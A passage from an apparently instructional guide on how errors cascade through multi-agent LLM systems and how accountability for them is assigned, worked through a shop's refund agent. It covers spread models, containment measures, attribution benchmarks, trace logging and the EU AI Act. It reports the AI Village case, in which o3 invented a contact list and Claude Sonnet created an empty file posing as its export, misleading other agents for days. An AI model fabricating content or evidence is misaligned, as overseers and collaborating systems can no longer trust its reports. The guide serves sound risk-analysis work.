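| Fraud-scoring agent | Reads the order records, replies to the fraud check and uses the same model | A claim that the customer never made |
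| Stock-planning agent | Reads the order records | A wrong count of damaged goods |
| Accounts ledger | Reads the order records | A refund listed under the wrong order |
| Email-screening model | Uses the same model | The same misreading of a claim |
| Warehouse | Shares the compensation entry in each order | A reservation that nobody releases, so no replacement goes out |
| Customer's own software | Acts on the agent's emails | A promise that the shop can't keep |
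| Refund agent, on a later claim | Reads its own old notes | A false note about the customer |

*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists messages, shared memory and retrieved documents as routes for false information. Errors spread when an agent takes another agent's output as a premise, or stores unverified claims and reuses them. The order record is one such shared memory.

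### Following one false record

Daniel's kettle arrived cracked, but the agent refunded Maria and wrote "kettle arrived cracked" in her record. That night, the fraud-scoring agent counts this as a claim by Maria and lowers her rating. A month later her toaster arrives broken, the fraud check doesn't clear her, and so the refund agent passes her claim to staff. If a busy employee refuses it and writes "suspected false claim", her rating will fall again. The map has a loop because the fraud-scoring agent reads the records and its replies affect what is added to them. In a loop like this, an error's effects can grow even if nobody repeats the error.

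At first, the stock-planning agent and the ledger both have correct totals even though the order is wrong, because a kettle of that model did arrive cracked and $60 did leave the shop. When Daniel complains, staff pay him and write "kettle arrived cracked" in his record too. The stock-planning agent then counts two broken kettles, and the ledger lists $120 of refunds for one. One such error hardly matters if the shop sells 400 kettles a month, but if the agent confuses orders several times a week, the shop may drop a good supplier.

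Correcting Maria's record won't correct her rating, so for each arrow the team should also write down how a correction would reach the next system. An accountant can reverse a ledger entry, but somebody may have to make the fraud-scoring agent recalculate.

In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues describe a real case of a stored falsehood that was hard to remove, from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file named as if it were an export of the list. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist, and each agent lost more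 than eight hours.

Reid and colleagues suggest labelling each shared file with its creator and the evidence it is based on. In the order record, the shop could separate entries written by a tool, such as "photograph opened at 14:02", from the agent's conclusions, such as "kettle arrived cracked".

### Failures with a shared cause

In a common-cause failure, several parts fail together because they share a weakness, so the failure doesn't have to spread from one part to another. If an update makes the shop's language model worse at spotting edited photographs, the refund agent may accept a false claim and the fraud-scoring agent may clear it on the same day.

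Suppose each of the two agents is wrong on 5% of claims. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25% of claims, or two or three of the day's 1,000. But if 40% of each agent's errors come from a weakness in the model they share, and so occur on the same claims, both are wrong on roughly 2.1%, or 21 claims a day. The fraud check is then much less useful than its own error rate suggests. The dependent validator in the walkthrough has the same problem.

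Using models from different companies gives limited protection against a failure spreading. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 models by Kim and others, in which two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The AI Village agents came from different companies, and the false list still spread.

Shared credentials can also spread a failure. If the refund agent and the warehouse use the same account to write to the order records, suspending that account to stop bad refunds will also stop replacements. The team can find these dependencies by asking, for each shared item, what else would stop or go wrong if it failed.

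### Two simple models of how errors spread

If a run has ten steps and each is 98% reliable, about 82% of runs (0.98¹⁰) finish without an error. At 1,000 runs a day, more than 180 would contain an error. This calculation assumes that steps fail independently, that any error spoils the run and that no later step repairs it.

Assuming that steps fail independently can make the result too pessimistic. Suppose 95% of claims are easy and the agent never gets them wrong, while on the other 5% it fails at 40% of steps. Each step is still 98% reliable on average, but about 95% of runs finish without an error because the errors fall on the same few claims. The shop can test for this by checking whether errors in its trials tend to occur in the same runs.

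A branching model is better for errors that reach several systems at once. Suppose each faulty system feeds three others, and has a 40% chance of passing the error to each of them. It causes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 new errors on average, so the number of new errors grows by a fifth at each stage. If the chance is only 20%, each error causes 0.6 new ones and the cascade dies out. The average number of affected systems, including the first, is then:

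1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5

The team can keep each error from causing an average of one or more new errors by making each link less likely to pass errors on or by removing links. If each system has only two readers and each link has a 40% chance of passing the error on, each error causes 0.8 new ones on average. The cascade still dies out, though it affects five systems on average.

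These figures are averages, so a single test can mislead. Even when each error causes an average of 1.2 new ones, about 56% of cascades die out by chance, often because none of the systems that read from the first faulty system pick up the error. If the team plants one false record in a test system and it doesn't spread, they have learned very little about whether other errors would.

In the branching model, there are always new systems to affect, each link works independently and nobody corrects anything. But a shop with seven connected systems will quickly run out of unaffected ones. The model also gives each system only one chance to pick up the error from a given source, though a system can read a stored record many times. If a system rereads Maria's record every night and has a 20% chance each time of acting on the false note, it has about an 89% chance of doing so at least once in ten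 nights. Removing the note quickly may therefore matter more than making any single reading safer.

### Six ways for groups of agents to fail

Neither model explains why one agent accepts another's mistake. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) sets out six failure modes for agents that one organisation controls. The paper comes from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. The shop examples below are invented.

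| Failure mode | Example in the shop | What a designer can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure: agents accept and build on a mistake | The refund agent records 100 damaged kettles instead of 10, and the stock-planning agent cancels the next order | Whether each receiving agent checks for implausible values |
| Communication failure: information gets lost or misread | "Resolved" means "paid" to one agent and "refused" to another | Definitions of terms, and when an agent must ask |
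| Monoculture collapse: similar agents share a blind spot | Every agent misses the same edited photograph | Which models, training data and prompts the agents share |
| Conformity bias: agents reinforce one another's errors | Three agents discuss a claim and two adopt the first one's wrong answer | Whether agents see other answers before giving their own |
| Deficient theory of mind: an agent misjudges what another knows or will do | The refund agent leaves out a delivery date because it assumes the warehouse has it | Who holds which information, and who has to pass it on |
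| Mixed motives: agents' separate goals conflict | One agent's target is fast refunds and another's is few refunds, so each works around the other | Targets, shared budgets and who settles conflicts |

How the agents are arranged affects which of these to check first. Mixed motives typically arise where each agent has its own lasting job and no coordinator sees everything. This is true of the shop, where different departments probably set up the refund, fraud-scoring and stock-planning agents. Conformity bias is a bigger concern for agents that discuss a problem together, which the shop's agents don't do.

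Reid and colleagues describe a test for cascading failures. In their hypothetical example, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K", and other agents then order materials, rearrange the factory and book trucks for ten times the real demand. They propose planting that error in an isolated copy of the system, adding up its cost across all the agents, and measuring how long a manager who sees only the final plans takes to trace the problem back to the chart. The shop could run the same test by planting a false "damaged goods" record and timing its finance staff.

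### When other organisations run some of the agents

The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues extends the analysis to agents that one organisation doesn't control. It distinguishes three settings by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

| Setting | New problems | What the designer can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | The six failure modes above, along with information leaking between users | Every agent, prompt, log, permission and message format |
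| Several organisations share an agreement | Partners read the same field differently, compete for a shared resource or can't reverse each other's actions | Its own agents, the agreement, the shared formats and the results of joint tests |
| Open environment with no central authority | Strangers' agents, poisoned public tools, and one party posing as many | Its own agent's permissions and limits, and which outside services it may contact |

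The settings build on one another, so a shop that works with a courier's agent can still have all the problems of a single organisation. A shared message format wouldn't necessarily stop the two from interpreting "delivered" differently. It could mean "left at the depot" to the courier and "in the customer's hands" to the shop, so their agreement has to define the word.

Reid and colleagues warn that a customer may be using an agent too, so the refund agent may not belong in the first row, even though the shop runs everything on its side. A customer who has logged in and accepted the shop's terms is closer to the second row, and an unidentified sender belongs in the third. The shop can't inspect a stranger's agent, so it should treat every message as untrusted and limit how many claims one sender can open.

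The report draws on published research and conversations with companies. It presents a selection of failures and does not estimate how common they are. The conversations suggested that few organisations deliberately connect agents from different departments. Agents more often interact by accident, through shared documents, calendars and code, so for many organisations a list of shared records will be more useful than a diagram of messages between agents.

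### Experiments on the arrangement of agents

Adding agents can spread errors or catch them, and how the agents are arranged seems to matter a great deal. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. The tasks came from six benchmarks covering web browsing, finance, planning, office work, software and computer terminals. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and computing budget, and a single agent served as the baseline.

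Kim and colleagues found that errors in the traces were amplified 17.2 times when agents worked separately and the system combined their results without checking them. With a coordinator that checked the work before combining it, the factor was 4.4. These factors can't be multiples of the failure rate for whole tasks, since if a single agent failed 10% of its tasks, the unchecked system would fail 172% of them. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that if agents do separate subtasks and err independently, *n* agents can multiply the chance of overall failure by at most *n*. The figures from Kim and colleagues are therefore good evidence that unchecked errors multiply as the agents work, but they don't measure how many customers would get a wrong answer.

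Using several agents had mixed effects on task performance. A team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents can work on separate parts of a problem. On planning tasks, where each step depends on the last, every team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70%. Teams tended to lose their advantage once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. A refund claim is a short sequence of dependent steps that one agent can usually complete, so these results give the shop little reason to split it among several agents.

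Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, followed a single false claim through groups of agents. They counted an agent as affected if it repeated or relied on the claim, but not if it rejected the claim. They then fitted a model with two probabilities: that an affected agent passes the claim to a given reader in one round, and that an affected agent drops it.

| Arrangement | Passes the claim on | Drops the claim | Agents affected at the end |
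|---|---|---|---|
| Central hub | 67% | 0% | 100% |
| Chain of layers | 92% | 0.5% | 92% |
| Layers with sideways messages | 85% | 2% | 82% |
| Decentralised network | 37% | 2.5% | 98% |

The decentralised network had by far the lowest chance of passing the claim on, yet almost every agent ended up affected because each heard the claim from several others over several rounds and rarely dropped it. The central hub spread the claim to everyone, which may seem to contradict Kim and colleagues. The findings probably differ because a coordinator that checks results can stop an error, while one that only passes messages along can spread it to every agent.

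Xie and colleagues also derive a threshold like the one in the branching model. A small error grows at first if:

β × ρ(A) > δ

Here β is the chance that an agent passes the claim on, and δ is the chance that it drops the claim. A is a table of which agents read which, and ρ(A) is its spectral radius, a measure of how strongly the connections feed back on themselves. If five agents all read one another, ρ(A) is 4. With the fitted values for the decentralised network, βρ(A) is 0.37 × 4 = 1.48, which is greater than the δ of 0.025, so the error grows. To stop it by changing β alone, the shop would have to reduce β to below 1%. Getting agents to drop false claims would be at least as important.

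If information moves only one way, ρ(A) is zero and the formula doesn't detect the risk, even when every agent passes the error to the next. The formula is therefore useful for finding dangerous loops, but one-way pipelines call for the chain model. The fitted values come from errors planted in particular test systems, so the shop can't use them as estimates for its own system.

Later agents in a pipeline can repair earlier errors, but they can also spoil correct work. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) measured both effects in a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic. As the executor, Claude Sonnet 4 repaired errors from the previous stage at a rate of 10.01% and spoiled correct outputs at a rate of 0.25%. As the critic, it repaired errors at a rate of 3.04% and spoiled correct outputs at a rate of 1.90%.

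Suppose these figures are the shares of wrong and correct outputs that the agent changes, and that 50 of the 1,000 outputs it receives are wrong. The executor would repair five and spoil two or three. The critic would repair one or two and spoil 18. It would repair more outputs than it spoiled only if over 38% of those it received were wrong. All the models in this experiment are now old, and newer ones may be better critics. But the calculation is worth repeating for any added checker, because when most outputs are correct, even a low rate of spoiling them can outweigh the repairs.

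### Scoring a failure path

When the map shows several paths, the team has to choose which to block first. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for each path. The analyst describes the path as a sequence of failures in seven layers: physical state, sensors, data, computing, actions, environment and timing. At each layer, the failure can be corruption, delay, omission, replay or abuse of a connection. The false note about Maria would begin as corrupted data and end as a wrong action.

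The score is:

Risk = (frequency × reachability × exploitability × severity × amplification) ÷ K

Reachability is how exposed the path is, exploitability is how feasible the failure is, and amplification is how far the harm widens along the path. K, the control-effectiveness ratio, is the chance of a catastrophe within a fixed period without the controls, divided by the chance with them. Karim and colleagues calculate both chances from a Markov model, where the system moves at set rates between states such as safe, compromised, detected, contained and catastrophic.

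Suppose there is a 30% chance that a false note will make a customer lose a refund they are owed within a month. If labelling the source of each note reduces this to 10%, K is 3. If a weekly review reduces it to 15%, K is 2. The numerator is the same for both controls, so labelling leaves two-thirds as much risk as the review. The shop can compare them without deciding how bad a lost refund is.

Comparing different systems is less reliable. Karim and colleagues score a warehouse robot at 2,563,283 and a financial-services agent at 966,412, which makes the robot about 2.65 times as risky. But they assigned the robot twice the severity and a higher amplification, which alone account for a factor of 2.64, so the scores mostly reflect the judgements that went into them. The probabilities are also illustrative, since the model gives the financial agent a 22% chance of catastrophe within 0.75 seconds.

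Karim and colleagues say that the scores are only for comparison and don't correspond to money or physical damage. They ran 5,000 simulations per case, but these show how the score varies with the assumed inputs, not how often real agents fail. A bank therefore can't use a score of 966,412 to decide whether its agent is safe enough. Even a comparison of two controls depends on the rates in the Markov model, which somebody has to measure or guess.

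The method has two more limits that matter for cascades. First, an analyst can multiply the ratios of two controls only if the controls work independently. If the labels and the review did, their combined K would be 6, but if reviewers simply trust the labels, the review adds much less. Second, the proof behind the score covers only single paths, and extending it to systems of several agents with overlapping controls is left to future work.

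The shop could still use K by measuring it. If 60 of 200 planted notes lead to a wrong refusal without the labels, and 20 of 200 do with them, K is 3. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 1.9 to 4.8, so this evidence alone isn't enough to choose between two controls with similar K values.

### Cutting the links

Each containment measure acts on particular links, so the team should mark it on the map next to the arrows it affects.

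| Measure | Link it cuts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | From the agent to all its readers, by limiting what goes out before anyone notices | Honest customers wait on busy days |
| Validation at the handoff | From the order record to the systems that read it | It rejects some correct records and misses believable false ones |
| Different models | The weakness that the refund and fraud-scoring agents share | The shop has two models to pay for and test after updates |
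| Circuit breaker, which stops a link when activity looks abnormal | From the agent to stock planning, for example | It stops correct records along with false ones |
| Waiting period before other systems read a record | From the order record to stock planning and the ledger | Both work with older information |

Validating what agents pass to each other is probably the best place to start. If validation catches half the errors on every link, a 40% chance of passing an error on becomes 20%, and the growing cascade in the earlier example dies out. Reid and colleagues recommend replacing free text between agents with fixed fields that a program can check. One field could hold the result of the email address check that would have caught Daniel's claim. As with the monitors, a program can't verify whether the kettle is broken.

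Xie and colleagues built a plugin for agents that exchange messages. It tracks where each claim came from and intervenes when a false one spreads, without changing how the agents connect. It prevented the error from taking hold by the end of the run in at least 89% of runs. The shop would need something similar for its database, because its agents mostly communicate through records.

A circuit breaker needs a threshold. Suppose the shop normally records about 50 damaged items a day, and the breaker stops the feed to stock planning at 80. Ordinary variation will rarely trip it, though the January returns might. It will quickly catch a fault that marks every return as damaged, but not one that adds ten false records a day, which will leave the stock-planning agent with 300 of them after a month. Staff are more likely to find slow errors like this in the random sample of claims they already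 review.

A breaker also needs a rule for what happens after it trips. The stock-planning agent could use yesterday's numbers for a day or two without much harm. But if the fraud check stops, every claim goes to staff, who will have hundreds to handle by evening.

Every new control can break something that worked, so the team should test it on a copy of the system. *EAIR* (2026) describes a way to do this for company workflows. One agent changes the controls in a small simulated version of the workflow. Because models tend to favour their own work, a separate agent compares the old and new versions before any test begins. In the shop's test, some of the planted records should be true, so the team can see whether customers with broken kettles still get their money.

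## Assigning accountability before anything fails

If the refund agent pays the wrong customer, somebody has to notice, stop further payments, explain the mistake and correct it. The shop should decide who will do each of these before it deploys the agent, because once money has gone missing, everyone involved has a reason to blame somebody else.

### Causing a failure, answering for it and being liable

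Roughly, a party causes a failure if the failure would not have happened without something the party did or failed to do. Accountability means having to answer for the failure, whether or not the party caused it. Liability is a legal obligation to compensate someone or accept a penalty.

The party that causes a failure may not be the one that should explain it or the one that gets sued. Daniel helped cause the refund to Maria by typing 1182 instead of 1128, but it would be absurd to make him explain it. The agent also helped cause it by accepting Maria's order, but holding the agent accountable would achieve nothing because it has no money to repay and no job to lose. The head of customer service gave the agent its authority and should have to explain the refund, even if they have never heard of Daniel. If Daniel goes to court, he will probably sue the shop as a company.

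### How blame gets lost or lands on the wrong person

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision that it becomes hard to identify anyone responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). The refund agent has the same problem. One company trained its model, another may have connected the tools, a policy editor wrote the page it reads, and a duty manager approves its larger payments. After a wrong refund, each of them can truthfully say that someone else could have prevented it.

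Andreas Matthias made a stronger claim in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control its behaviour. A machine that keeps learning during use may do things that neither its maker nor its operator could foresee or prevent. He concluded that nobody can fairly be held responsible in those cases. The refund agent's model doesn't learn from each claim, but nobody can predict exactly what it will do with the next one, so a similar argument applies.

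Deborah Johnson replied in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that such a gap is not inevitable, because people choose whether to use a machine they can't fully control and can agree beforehand who will answer for it. This seems right for the shop, which can't predict which refund will be wrong but knows that some will be, just as an employer knows that new staff will make mistakes.

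Assigning duties in advance doesn't close every responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), separate culpability, or deserving blame, from moral accountability, public accountability and the active duty to prevent harm. A team can decide in advance who will explain a wrong refund and who must prevent the next one, but that doesn't make anyone culpable. If everybody took reasonable care, perhaps nobody deserves blame, which is much harder to accept when someone has died than when $60 has been lost.

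Blame can also fall on human operators who had only limited control over the automated systems that failed. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) examines accidents where this happened, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447. The title compares the operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that they protect the technology, by absorbing the blame, rather than the driver. A handful of case studies can't show how often this happens, but the duty manager, whose name is on every refund over $100, could be blamed in the same way.

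### The accountability table

For each high-priority failure on the worksheet, the team asks four questions:

1. Who could prevent it?
2. Who can stop it once it has begun?
3. Who must explain it to the people affected?
4. Who must repair the damage?

The team then checks whether each person has the authority and the information to do the job. If someone lacks either, the team has to change the design or name someone else. The register of decision rights records who delegated each decision, so it is a good place to start looking.

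Suppose Daniel and Maria had each bought a $150 coffee grinder instead of a kettle, so the refund needs the duty manager's approval. An outside company, the integrator, built the agent on a language model that it rents from a model provider. The approval screen reads "Refund $150 for order 1182". The duty manager, who supervises the agent, approves the refund, and the money goes to Maria.

| Party | Prevent | Stop | Explain | Repair |
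|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Train a model that is better at noticing mismatched names | Nothing | Report any recent change to the model | Nothing |
| Integrator | Return an order only if the sender's email address matches it | Switch off the payment tool | Supply the trace | Correct the tool |
| Shop | Require that check in the contract | Suspend the agent | Write to Daniel and Maria | Pay Daniel and correct Maria's record |
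| Duty manager | Nothing | Reject the refund | Report what the screen showed | Nothing |

Most columns list several parties, so the team picks one lead per column. Without a lead, the integrator may wait for the shop to request the email check while the shop assumes it already exists. The team uses the next table to check whether the leads can do what the shop expects.

| Duty | Lead | Authority | Information | Change before deployment |
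|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Integrator's lead developer | Only if the shop orders the work | Doesn't know how often customers mistype order numbers | Put the email check in the contract |
| Stop | Duty manager | Can reject any refund over $100 | The screen doesn't show who sent the claim | Show the claim next to the name on the order |
| Explain | Head of customer service | Can write to both customers | The integrator keeps the trace | Give the shop access to traces within a day |
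| Repair | Head of finance | Can pay Daniel but can't change Maria's fraud rating | Hears of the mistake only if someone complains | Let finance order a new rating, and send it a daily list of mismatches |

All four leads fail at least one check. The duty manager is the most exposed because they have full power to reject the refund but no way to see that it is wrong. If the shop deployed the agent like this, the manager would become one of Elish's crumple zones.

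The model provider doesn't take the lead on any of the failures because it knows nothing about the shop's orders. It still matters to the contract, since a change to the model can change how the agent treats claims. IMDA advises organisations to agree with outside suppliers on who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. It also advises them to ask for technical features such as logs of tool calls and a separate identity for each agent. If a supplier won't provide these, IMDA suggests finding another product or giving the agent less to do. Reid and colleagues point out that some failures involving other organisations' agents are beyond any single deployer's control. An accurate table will leave the cells for those failures empty.

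IMDA divides the duties within an organisation among senior decision makers, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users. In one of its case studies, the accounting firm PwC Singapore made a similar division for agents that draft internal reports. The owner of the use case is accountable for responsible use, a risk team advises on controls, developers maintain and monitor the system, and staff must check each draft before using it. The case study doesn't report whether this division worked when a draft was wrong.

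### Whether supervisors will keep checking

A lead who has authority and good information may still stop paying attention. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) tried to anticipate this and other risks of agents at work. They had GPT-4o mini write up to five risk scenarios for each of 2,078 computer-based tasks from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. They prompted the model to consider the agent's abilities, its interactions with people and the wider effects. The model also labelled each scenario by severity and by whether the agent replaced or assisted the worker.

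This produced 8,356 scenarios. Forty-five workers in ten occupations rated a sample from their own jobs an average of 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility. A second model rated the whole set. La Malfa and colleagues then added 222 reported incidents and 11 failures from a test of live agents, and sorted everything into 15 categories.

The largest category, at 30.6% of the generated scenarios, was agents acting wrongly, for instance by misreading data or giving bad advice. In 69.5% of these, a person was working with the agent. The next largest, at 21.3%, was the erosion of workers' abilities. Most of these scenarios (17% of the total) involved people who no longer question or check the agent's work. When agents replaced workers completely, the scenarios more often involved financial losses and operational failures.

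"Unaccountable delegation" appears in the title but isn't one of the 15 categories, so the study doesn't measure how often nobody is accountable. Its percentages describe what a language model wrote when prompted, and La Malfa and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real workplaces. The workers' ratings show that the scenarios are believable. The shop could usefully treat "the duty manager stops checking" as a failure mode with its own row, and measure it with the planted wrong refunds described earlier.

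### Degree of responsibility

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to put a number on each party's part in an outcome, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). A party's degree of responsibility is:

1/(1 + k)

Here *k* is the fewest other changes needed before the outcome depends on that party. A party that played no causal part scores 0.

Suppose the duty manager and a finance clerk both approve a wrong refund. If the payment needed both approvals, either of them could have stopped it alone. No other change is necessary, so *k* is 0 and each scores 1. If either approval was enough, the manager's refusal would have made no difference because the clerk had also approved. The payment depends on the manager only if we first change the clerk's decision, so *k* is 1 and each scores 1/2.

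The scores measure how close each party came to deciding the outcome alone. They aren't shares of a total, since they add up to 2 in one case and 1 in the other. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before one person's vote could change the result, so each voter scores 1/6.

Assigning blame in proportion to these scores would be a mistake. Daniel scores 1 for his typing error because the refund to Maria wouldn't have happened without it. The duty manager gets the same score whether the screen hid the sender's name or showed it in red. If any one of ten people can approve a refund and all ten do, each scores only 1/10. The shop could therefore reduce everybody's score by adding careless approvers, which would make wrong refunds more likely.

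Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, as the degree of responsibility a party should have expected given what it believed at the time. Suppose both approvals are necessary and the manager believes that 2% of the refunds on the screen are wrong. The expected responsibility for approving one is 0.02 × 1, or 0.02. If the screen showed two different names and the manager thought the refund was 90% likely to be wrong, the expected responsibility would be 0.9. This definition is closer to the ordinary idea of blame, but somebody still has to judge whether the manager ought to have known more, and whether 100 approvals a day left enough time to find out.

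The score also depends on what the analyst includes. The integrator scores 0 if the model of the refund leaves out the missing email check, but 1 if it includes the check, because adding it would have prevented the payment. This makes the score more useful at the design stage, for finding people who could prevent a failure, than afterwards, for judging them.

### Finding the faulty step automatically

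The shop handles 1,000 claims a day, so it would like software that reads a failed run and identifies the step that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first widely used benchmark for this task. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together on questions that need web searches or files.

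Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a run has several such mistakes, the earliest is the decisive error. This is close to a degree of responsibility of 1, but the two measures differ when a run contains two mistakes, either of which would have caused the failure on its own. The run would still fail if only one were corrected, so Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each a responsibility of 1/2. Zhang and colleagues assume that every step after the correction also goes right, so they assign all the responsibility to the earlier mistake.

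Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labelling, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels. The best automatic methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did considerably better. It uses a language model to work out which earlier steps each step took information from. It then marks suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and where it spread, and chooses the step whose correction would most plausibly have saved the run. In one example, one agent retrieves a correct table of films, another overlooks a film in it, and a later step reports the wrong total. DeFA picks the step that overlooked the film.

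They tested it on Who&When and on part of a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. The table compares it with two of the original methods. All three use the same 2026 model, GLM-5.2.

| Method | Right agent, Who&When | Right step, Who&When | Right step, Who&When Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole run at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 69.7% |
| Repeatedly choose the half containing the error | 54.9% | 31.5% | 64.3% |
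| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 80.3% |

DeFA also beat five other methods at finding the agent and the exact step at fault. But the simplest method's score rises from 17.9% to 69.7% when the benchmark changes to Pro, so Pro must be much easier. *ReCast* (2026) describes how Pro's creators built its 12,326 failures. They took a successful run, inserted one error and kept the run only if it then failed. This makes the cause much more certain than a human label does, but an inserted error may look different from a natural one.

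*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) reports that in two of Pro's systems, a simple word-counting classifier found the faulty step in 95 to 100% of runs by looking at each step's reasoning alone, without comparing steps. On another benchmark, a similar classifier found 65.7% of inserted errors but only 20% of natural ones. Models that hadn't trained on the labels seemed not to rely on one of the main giveaways, so DeFA's 80.3% may still be meaningful, but the 52.7% is a better guide to ordinary failures.

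*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.77% of one group of Who&When runs but the right step in only 6.90%, so it often blamed the right agent for the wrong reason. A company that penalized a supplier on that basis would be doing little more than guessing.

These tools may help an investigator decide where to start reading. DeFA gets within three steps of the error in 71.7% of Who&When runs, which saves a lot of time if a run has 100 steps. It is less useful for a ten-step refund, because three steps on either side covers most of the trace and a person might as well read all of it.

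### One failure, several correct answers

Accountability is hard to assign partly because researchers disagree about what counts as the source of a failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) separates the step where a run first went off course from the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for the point where failure became inevitable. If a later component was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it, they attribute the failure to that component.

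In the coffee grinder case, Zhang and colleagues' definition would probably place the failure at the moment the agent accepted Maria's order. Chen and colleagues' rule would instead assign the failure to whichever checker should have caught it. Their rule is for parts of a software system, where it helps developers find the check that needs fixing. Here it would assign the failure to the duty manager, who couldn't see the sender's name.

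Sometimes no step is at fault. *TRACE* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a company has lowered the limit for routine invoices from $50,000 to $25,000, but the agent's instruction file still contains the old number. The agent follows the file and routes a $45,000 invoice as routine. An investigator who looked only for a faulty step might blame the agent instead of asking who should have updated the file.

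People agree more on which step was critical in a failed run when the run is short. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators labelled this step, and their agreement was 0.91 (1 is perfect) on runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 on programming runs averaging 120. This is encouraging for refund runs, which are shorter still, although the programming tasks may also have been harder to judge for other reasons.

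### What a trace must record

The shop can work out what to store by asking what an investigator would need in order to answer each question about a failure.

| Question | What the trace must contain |
|---|---|
| What information did the agent have? | Its full input at every step, including old notes and tool results |
| Which rules was it following? | The versions of the model, instructions, policy page and tools |
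| What did it do? | Each tool call with its inputs, result, time and any error, recorded by the tool |
| Who authorised it? | The agent's identity, who delegated the decision and the limits at the time |
| What did the supervisor know? | The contents of the approval screen, the decision, and how long it took |
| Would another choice have changed the result? | A saved state from which the team can run the claim again |
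| Who else did it affect? | The systems and people that received the result |

Many logs contain only what the agent wrote. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the Who&When failures. They also collected 220 failures with complete traces and tested the effect of removing information. With the full trace, their main method identified the step responsible for the failure in 30% of cases. This fell to 23% without the system's configuration and task details, 19% without the agents' inputs, and 17% with both removed. Accuracy in identifying the responsible agent fell proportionally less, from 66% to 54%.

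The inputs matter because the same output can be reasonable or careless depending on what the agent read. If the trace contains only "refund $150 for order 1182", nobody can tell whether the agent misread Daniel's number or Daniel mistyped it.

The team can store an agent's own account of its reasoning, but should treat it as a clue rather than as evidence. IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) also argues that hidden reasoning makes agents hard to audit.

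*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that anyone who blames an agent's history for its behaviour should test this by restarting the same agent from the same saved state, with only the suspected part of the history changed. Suppose the team restores the state just after Daniel's message arrived and runs the claim 20 times, in a copy of the system that can't send real money. The agent pays Maria 19 times when the message contains 1182, but never when that number is changed to 1128 and everything else stays the same. That is good evidence that the typing error mattered. Further runs with Daniel's and Maria's email addresses added to the context would show whether the agent could have caught the error.

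The team needs to repeat the runs because the agent may choose differently each time. Chen and colleagues found that access to reruns raised the share of correctly identified steps only from 30.3% to 33.3%. A saved state therefore won't make attribution easy, but it does let the team test an explanation instead of arguing about it.

Storing all this text is cheap. If each claim takes ten steps and each step's input is 20 kilobytes, 1,000 claims a day come to about 200 megabytes, or 73 gigabytes a year, not counting photographs. Privacy is a bigger concern than storage, because the trace will hold Maria's address long after anyone needs it. The shop should limit who can open traces and delete routine ones after a fixed period long enough for complaints to arrive.

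### The law in October 2026

The party that can legally be made to pay or face a penalty may differ from the one in the shop's table. The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, which use it in their work. Most of the Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit.

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, give deployers instructions, and report serious incidents. Deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which is similar to the check on the duty manager. A company that puts its own name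 on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one, can become responsible for the provider's duties.

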